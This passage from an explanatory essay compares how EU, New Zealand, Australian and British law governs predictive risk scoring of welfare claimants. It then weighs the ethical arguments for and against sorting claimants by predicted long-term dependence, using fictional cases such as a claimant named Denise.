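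The "digital omnibus" on AI, a law amending the act, postponed the duties for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. As of December 2026, therefore, no early-warning model has to meet these duties yet. They include managing risks, keeping technical records, checking the quality of the data and making sure that staff can oversee the system.

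Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the omnibus also clarified the grace period for systems already in use. The original act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, or until they significantly changed the design. The Belgian health fund CM plans to launch a sick-leave warning system in 2027. If that system counts as high-risk, it could matter a great deal whether CM launches it before or after 2 December.

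### New Zealand's charter and internal review

New Zealand relies more on promises. The Ministry of Social Development signed the government's Algorithm Charter of July 2020. Agencies that sign it commit to explaining in plain language how algorithms inform their decisions, checking for bias, naming a public contact and offering a way to challenge decisions that an algorithm has informed. Each agency rates its own algorithms by how likely they are to harm people and how badly, and the commitments are firm only for those it rates as high-risk.

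The ministry also has its own Privacy, Human Rights and Ethics framework, which project teams use to assess the risks of using people's information in a new way. This can catch problems that a legal check would miss, such as the chance that school leavers would be upset to learn how the Youth Service had picked them out. But the ministry is reviewing its own work, and neither the framework nor the charter gives teenagers rights they can enforce in court.

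The Privacy Act 2020 limits the use of personal information for new purposes, with an exception for statistics and research that don't identify anyone in published results. That exception makes training a model easier to justify than scoring a named school leaver. Since May 2026, an agency that collects someone's information from another source has also had to tell that person, subject to several exceptions. This could affect the Youth Service, which receives lists of school leavers.

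### Australia after Robodebt

Australia's current reforms grew out of Robodebt, a scheme that wrongly claimed money back from hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients between 2015 and 2019. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Tomasz, the roofer, earns $32,000 between spring and autumn and nothing in winter. Robodebt would have treated him as earning $1,231 every fortnight, even when he was out of work, and might have billed him for his winter benefits.

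Robodebt calculated past debts rather than predicting future dependence, but it showed the danger of an agency relying on a computer's result and leaving the recipient to disprove it. In 2023 a royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. People would get plain-language explanations and a clear way to have decisions reviewed, and independent experts would be able to examine the algorithms. The commission also recommended that a public body monitor and audit automated decisions. The government consulted on a framework in late 2024.

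A narrower reform takes effect on 10 December 2026. Under a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act, organisations must say in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions a computer program makes and what kinds of personal information it uses. They must also disclose decisions that people make with a program's help, if the program's role is "substantially and directly related" to the decision. A risk score that strongly influences who has to attend a course would probably qualify. In this respect the Australian rule goes further than Article 22, but it requires only a general description on a website.

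### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Its new rules on automated decisions, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, have applied since February 2026. They generally let an organisation make significant decisions by computer if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to step in. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as claimants' health records.

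These safeguards apply only where no human has "meaningful involvement" in the decision. Under the act, anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, a question similar to the one the Austrian courts had to answer. But British courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, because it came after Britain left the EU, so a claimant can't count on the argument that the score itself is the decision.

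British public bodies also have a duty under the Equality Act 2010 to consider how their work affects groups such as women, disabled people and ethnic minorities. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken this duty by using facial recognition software without properly checking whether it was biased. The DWP would therefore risk breaking the duty if it ignored error rates for different groups, even if nobody had complained. Central government departments must also publish records of algorithms that significantly influence decisions about the public, with some exemptions.

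### What Denise could find out and contest

In the EU, Denise's right to an explanation depends on how much influence her caseworker has. If the score counts as an automated decision, the agency must give her meaningful information about the logic behind it. The Court of Justice has said this information must enable her to challenge the decision, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. If the caseworker really decides, Article 22 doesn't apply, and neither does the right to this information. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) has confirmed this, adding that the mere possibility of harm is not enough to trigger the right. The human involvement that made Austria's model lawful would therefore also have given jobseekers less right to know how it worked.

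| Law | What she can find out | What she can contest |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, caseworker decides | The personal data the agency holds about her, including her score | Wrong data; she can also object to the scoring, but the agency may continue if it has compelling reasons |
| GDPR, score counts as a decision | Also how the system reached the result | The decision itself, before a human |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027, if high-risk | The system's role in a decision that significantly affects her, and the main reasons for that decision | She can complain to the national supervisory authority |
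| New Zealand | Her data, and the reasons for a decision about her | Wrong data and benefit decisions; the charter also promises a way to challenge decisions informed by algorithms |
| Australia | Her data and, from 10 December 2026, a general description of automated decisions | Benefit decisions, first within the agency and then at a tribunal |
| Britain | Her data; if no human was meaningfully involved, that a significant automated decision was made | An automated decision, before a human; a sanction, before a tribunal |

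Nearly all of these rights are easier to use against a sanction than against a flag. Denise would get a dated letter about a sanction, and a tribunal could cancel it. But a flag may only change how long a caseworker spends with her, and she may never learn that it exists.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal accepted a similar gap. It struck down the rules on profiling but held that the constitution didn't require a separate appeal against the type of help an office assigned to someone. Halina, who was one point over the cutoff for training, could have lost her place on a course with no separate way to challenge her profile. HIIG reported that some people tried to game the system instead.

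People whom a model misses are in an even weaker position. A claimant who is not flagged, and so is not offered help, has no decision to appeal. She could ask for her data and find a low score, but she would first have to suspect that the agency was scoring people.

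## Is it right to sort claimants by predicted dependence?

An agency could satisfy every court and regulator and still treat claimants wrongly. Suppose everyone agrees that Denise has a 62% risk of a long stay on benefits and that a training course would lower it to 50%. They could still disagree about whether the agency should have scored her and what it may do with the score.

### A duty to act before the harm

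Alan Milburn, a former British health secretary, spent a year reviewing why nearly a million young people are not in education, employment or training. In his foreword to the Department for Work and Pensions' *From a Welfare State to a Working State* (2026), he asks whether the country will "invest before failure becomes entrenched" or pay for the consequences afterwards.

The moral case for early warning starts from the same thought. If officials can see that Denise is heading for years of poverty, and can lower the risk at modest cost, they wrong her by waiting until it has happened. Sending her money every month doesn't fulfil their duty to lower that risk. William Beveridge, whose 1942 report shaped the British welfare state, wrote in a passage Pickles quotes that a government that pays "doles" still has to keep unemployment and disease to a minimum.

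Concern for someone's future can lead to neglect of her needs today, though. The New Economics Foundation, a think tank, says in *Five tests for the Milburn review* (2026) that Milburn wants to shift priorities from immediate financial support to long-term life chances. It argues that young people can't build long-term prospects if they can't pay for basics now. Denise needs rent money and a job this month, and so does a claimant with a score of 20%.

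A defender of scoring can accept all this, and agree that both claimants should get their full benefit and, if there is room, a place on the course. But when there are too few places, the agency has to put people in some order, and choosing whoever applies first or complains most isn't neutral either.

In his foreword, Milburn also says he dislikes the official term "NEET" because it becomes a label, and he complains that the system often behaves as if young people's "story has already been decided". His warning applies to forecasts too. A risk score could get help to 19-year-old Ellie sooner, but it could also give her adviser a prediction that she will probably stay on benefits.

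### Consistent treatment

Claimants with the same record should have the same chance of help, whoever their caseworker is. Sansone and Zhu think better predictions may reduce the conscious and unconscious biases common in human decisions, according to *Algorithms 22% more accurate at predicting welfare dependency*, a University of Exeter press release on the Australian study. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan argued in 2019 that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people, because an analyst can measure an algorithm's bias and change the formula.

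Fixed rules can also favour particular groups. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) summarises an argument by Johnson and Zhang that officials choose categories by intuition and seldom test whether the categories serve their purpose, so an organised interest group can get its own members included.

But a mistaken model mistreats people across the whole system, not just one prejudiced caseworker's clients. Wang and colleagues add that fairness needs continual argument, which happens, however messily, when people make the decisions. A formula keeps applying one fixed idea of fairness. Defenders of the models reply that one mistake repeated thousands of times is easier to find than thousands of different ones, provided somebody looks for it.

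In Sansone and Zhu's proposal, caseworkers' discretion can conflict with consistent treatment. Sansone says in the press release that algorithms should complement human expertise, not replace it, but whenever a caseworker departs from the score, two people with identical records may get different treatment. If caseworkers always follow the score, treatment is consistent, but their judgement no longer protects Denise from a bad prediction. An agency could compromise by making an offer to everyone above the threshold and letting caseworkers add people but not remove them. If the model picks 150 people and caseworkers add 20, favouritism can affect only those 20.

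### People nobody is looking for

Alun Francis writes in his foreword to McKnight and Kayitale's October 2026 study for the Social Mobility Commission that long-term recipients have had little attention, even in current debates about welfare reform. A client who attends every meeting and never complains can go years without anyone asking what would help her. A list of claimants with high scores would at least bring her to someone's notice.

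However, McKnight and Kayitale used a household survey to reveal the group, without scoring anybody for an agency. The remedies in Francis's foreword don't depend on individual scores either. He wants support for lone parents to combine benefits with skills training, childcare and family support. He wants policymakers to face the concentration of disadvantage in certain places, often seaside and post-industrial towns, and to ask whether the welfare system adds to it. He also wants more attention to adult skills, which he calls the least well-resourced part of the skills system.

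An adviser learns at the first interview whether someone is a single parent or has no qualifications. Because 72% of single-parent families receive benefits long-term, offering childcare to all of them would mostly reach long-term recipients. Scores become useful later, when a jobcentre has to choose between people in the same category, for example if it has 500 single parents and only 50 places on a course. A national survey can't help it make that choice.

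### Whose problem is it?

Francis's remedies suggest a deeper objection, that a personal score locates the problem in the claimant rather than in their circumstances. The New Economics Foundation argues that the government should concentrate on the barriers that hold young people back, many of which depend on where they live, and challenge attempts to blame them. It favours quicker mental health support, more apprenticeships and college places, and employment support from trusted local organisations. The Social Mobility Commission's *SMC Response to Call for Evidence on Young People NEET Milburn Review* (2026) similarly recommends looking for "opportunity traps" instead of simply diagnosing a young person's status. Both arguments concern youth policy and are not critiques of prediction.

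The argument also depends on the premise that an agency with personal scores will respond by trying to change the person. This is plausible because the scores go to caseworkers, who can send Denise on a course but can't open a nursery or restore a bus route.

Suppose the agency flags 50 single mothers in a town with ten free nursery places, and none of them can work without a place. If it coaches all 50, ten get a place and go to work, the same number as without coaching. If it coaches only 25, those 25 might take most of the places, and an evaluation comparing them with the other 25 would find that coaching works, even though still only ten of the mothers would be in work.

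Sansone and Zhu could answer that a score doesn't show why someone is at risk, and that they suggest responses such as housing assistance and mental health services. Fifty high scores in one town might even lead the agency to notice the missing nursery. But prediction can also narrow the remedies officials consider. Wang and colleagues give an example from American courts, which use models to predict which defendants will fail to turn up. Researchers found that reminding defendants of the date reduced absences, a remedy officials would not have found from risk scores.

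The strength of the objection depends on the obstacle a claimant faces. If a course lowers Denise's risk from 62% to 50%, it can solve part of her problem. For the 50 mothers, better scores would only help the agency choose who gets the ten nursery places.

### Judging Denise by other people

Denise's 62% describes what happened to earlier claimants whose records looked like hers. Wang and colleagues show why this can be troubling with the fictional state of West Dakota, which drops its age limit for driving and licenses only applicants whose predicted accident risk is low. In their example, neighbourhood and wealth strongly predict accidents. A careful 17-year-old who has passed her driving test could therefore be refused a licence because of her neighbours' crashes.

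The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that treating people as individuals means giving weight to how they have shaped their lives and respecting their ability to make their own choices. By that standard, an agency that acts on Denise's score without asking about her plans treats her badly, even if the score is accurate.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended generalisation in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that supposedly individual judgements rely on it too. A caseworker who hears about the café and decides that Denise will be fine draws on what she knows of other cafés and other sisters. Few patients feel insulted when a doctor offers cancer screening to everyone over 50, although the doctor is judging them by what happened to other people.

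Schauer seems right that generalising isn't wrong in itself. The doctor's patients have little to resent because they can turn down the scan. If the doctor could fine them for missing it, they might reasonably ask why they should be obliged to have a scan because other people had tumours.

Wang and colleagues also cite Hardt and Kim, who found that models in many fields are hardly more accurate than ones that use only people's circumstances and nothing attributable to their own choices. If that is also true for benefits, a high score is less insulting to Denise, because it is weak evidence about her character, and it is a poor reason to demand more effort from her.

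### Who gets watched

In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued that governments try out intrusive systems on poor people, who can't easily refuse. One example was the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to estimate which children are at risk of maltreatment. Wang and colleagues recount that the model learned from records of public services, which included therapy that parents got through those services but not therapy they paid for privately. Eubanks also found that families who felt watched might withdraw from community networks that could have supported them.

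Writing about welfare in general, Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned in a 2019 report to the General Assembly that governments were using digital systems to predict, monitor and punish the behaviour of people on benefits. He urged them to use the technology to raise living standards instead. An agency could do this, for instance, by searching its existing records for people who qualify for a payment but don't receive it.

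Sansone and Zhu's best answer is that their model needs no new surveillance, because it uses data that caseworkers can already see. It does avoid collecting new data, but a forecast of Denise's next four years is still new information about her that she didn't supply. The state also helps homeowners who get tax relief on their pensions, but no official estimates how long they will need that help.

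The agency could intrude much less on claimants' privacy with little loss of accuracy. In the Australian study, an ordinary regression on ten variables predicted nearly as well as the full combination of algorithms. Analysts would need the full records to choose the ten, but the agency wouldn't have to look up everyone's house moves and family history each time it ran the model.

### Is a long stay a fault?

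Pickles writes that Britain "confused cash with compassion" and forgot that "not all income sources are equal". On this view, spending a long time on benefits is bad even for someone with enough to live on, because benefits can't provide what work does.

Critics reply that the law often intends people to draw a benefit for years. A notice for a talk on McKnight and Kayitale's research says that some people may need longer-term support. Parliament gave Graham a pension because he can't work, and Priya a top-up because her wages don't cover the cost of raising two children. The New Economics Foundation rejects the contrast between work and "welfare dependency", which it thinks ignores how hard the job market is for young people.

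An agency can predict dependence without disapproving of it, just as hospitals predict which patients will need to come back without blaming them. The agency's definition of success is what matters. A hospital would be alarmed if a sick patient stayed away, but an agency that measures only time on benefits would count it as a success if shame kept Priya from claiming.

The agency could meet this objection by predicting something else, such as years in poverty or years out of work among people who want a job. Priya's top-up would then count as part of the solution. Pickles may still be right that work would give some recipients more than money, which is a reason to offer them a way into work but not to treat claiming as a fault.

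### Who has to prove that it works?

The discussion so far has assumed agreement about how accurate these systems are and what effects they have. In practice people seldom agree on these facts, and Wang and colleagues argue that those who build and use the systems should have to establish them. They criticise what they call predictive optimisation, which means using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. A college does this if it admits applicants by their predicted marks, but not if it admits everyone above a certain test score or uses machine learning to rank whole schools.

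"Against Predictive Optimization" examines the use of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their futures. It reviews 387 articles, reports and web pages, finds 47 possible examples, and studies eight important ones in detail, in fields such as criminal justice, hiring and lending. It tests each of the eight against seven flaws and argues that engineers can't remove these flaws without losing what makes the approach attractive. None of the eight predicts benefit receipt, but every flaw has a parallel in the systems that sort benefit claimants and jobseekers.

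| Flaw | Parallel among claimants and jobseekers |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | Flemish counselling did little for the jobseekers at highest risk |
| The outcome isn't what the agency really cares about | Time on benefits also falls when someone loses a payment and has no job |
| The model meets different conditions in use | Catalan models overpredicted long unemployment after the pandemic |
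| Social outcomes are hard to predict | About 63 in 100 flags were wrong in Germany, even at the stricter threshold |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | The Flemish model wrongly flagged people of foreign origin more often |
| People can't effectively challenge the result | Poles couldn't appeal against their profile |
| People change their behaviour to suit the system | Some Poles tried to game the questionnaire |

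Developers of such systems usually promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and the public accepts the systems on that basis. Wang and colleagues' moral argument is that if these promises fail, those in charge are exceeding the power the public entrusted to them. The University of Exeter makes much the same promises in its press release: predictions that are 22% more accurate, possibly less bias, and a low cost.

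Sansone also mentions bail decisions, school dropout and hip replacements there as fields that already use machine learning. Wang and colleagues criticise examples from all three. The hip example comes from a proposal by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues to postpone knee and hip replacements for patients likely to die too soon to benefit. Applying it to the riskiest tenth of patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people, would have avoided 10,512 futile operations. It would also have delayed surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died, nearly four for each futile operation avoided.

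Wang and colleagues conclude that any such system is illegitimate until its developers show how it avoids the flaws. The evidence for such a broad presumption is weaker than it appears. They found only partial or circumstantial evidence for more than half of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, and they blame this partly on company secrecy. They also chose the eight systems partly because their effects were severe, so the findings may not apply to systems with milder effects.

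Caseworkers and fixed rules don't have to pass this test either, although several of the seven flaws affect them too. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse, and they propose some alternatives. One is a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. If 400 of 1,000 claimants have a risk above a modest level and the course has 100 places, the agency could draw 100 names from the 400. It would also learn whether the course works by comparing the claimants who were drawn with those who weren't, as Kentucky did with claimants whose scores tied.

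Another alternative is to prioritize categories of people that the public can understand and debate. American health workers were among the first to get Covid vaccines, partly because they faced the most risk and partly to recognize what they had done. A welfare agency could likewise put people who grew up in state care first, whatever their scores, because the state owes them something.

Putting the burden of proof on the developers seems right in most cases for a benefits agency, because claimants can't go to another one. Wang and colleagues say that a system needs stronger justification when people have little choice, the consequences are severe, or the system imposes burdens instead of offering opportunities.

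### One model, three uses

Suppose an agency's model flags 150 of 1,000 new claimants. Sixty of those flagged will become long-term recipients and 90 won't. The agency could offer the 150 a voluntary training course, require them to attend a monthly interview, or delete their names and map the predicted long-term claims by neighbourhood.

| Objection | Voluntary training | Compulsory interview | Map without names |
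|---|---|---|---|
| The problem lies in jobs, housing, health or care | Survives | Survives | Mostly answered, if money for services follows the map |
| It judges people by what others did | Weak, because they can refuse | Survives | Answered for individuals, though a neighbourhood can get a bad name |
| It watches the poor | Survives | Survives, and the interviews add to it | Weaker |
| It treats claiming as a fault | Depends on the outcome definition and the wording | Survives | Depends on the outcome definition |
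| The developers haven't shown that it works | Survives in a mild form | Survives in full | Outside the definition of predictive optimisation, but the map can still be wrong |

If the course is voluntary, the 90 false positives get a letter they didn't need. The agency has still scored all 1,000 people, including 850 who get nothing in return, so the complaint about surveillance still applies. Forty future long-term recipients get no letter. The agency could help them by opening the course to anyone who asks and using the scores only to decide whom to invite. It would also have to make sure that nobody is penalized for refusing, which means keeping no record of refusals that a later caseworker could use against them.

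The compulsory interview is much harder to defend. If the 90 would have left benefits after two months anyway, they attend 180 interviews for no purpose. If they miss one in ten, each of those 18 missed appointments could stop a payment to someone who never needed the interviews.

Supporters might argue that taxpayers fund the benefit and may ask for something in return, which would justify obligations on everyone who receives it. It doesn't explain why Denise should have more of them than the man at the next desk, who gets the same benefit and differs only in his forecast. Another defence, familiar from ParentsNext, is that some isolated people would stay away unless required to attend. The agency could reach them by requiring one appointment of everybody, or of everybody who has spent six months on benefits, which is at least a fact about the person rather than a forecast.

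The map changes the argument most because officials could use it to decide where to pay for nurseries, bus routes and evening classes, which is what the structural critics want. The Social Mobility Commission has called for something close to this for young people, with earlier help for those at risk, based on regional data and underlying risk factors. It also wants local partnerships and free public transport, which needs no forecast if every young person gets it.

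Wang and colleagues leave decisions about areas out of their critique, but they don't say all such decisions are legitimate. Their example is software used to decide where to send police. If the benefits agency gave its map to fraud investigators, people in the marked neighbourhoods would face more suspicion than before, even if the map named no one. In a village with three claimants, removing the names does little to hide who they are.

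The agency may not need a model to draw the map. Francis reports that 39% of working-age people in Blackpool were receiving out-of-work benefits in November 2025, compared with 23.1% across England. Officials can get figures like these by counting current recipients, which requires no individual forecasts and so would avoid most of the objection about surveillance.

But neither kind of map would help Denise if she lived in a prosperous town. Her risk would still be 62% and she might gain just as much from a course, yet the money would go to Blackpool.
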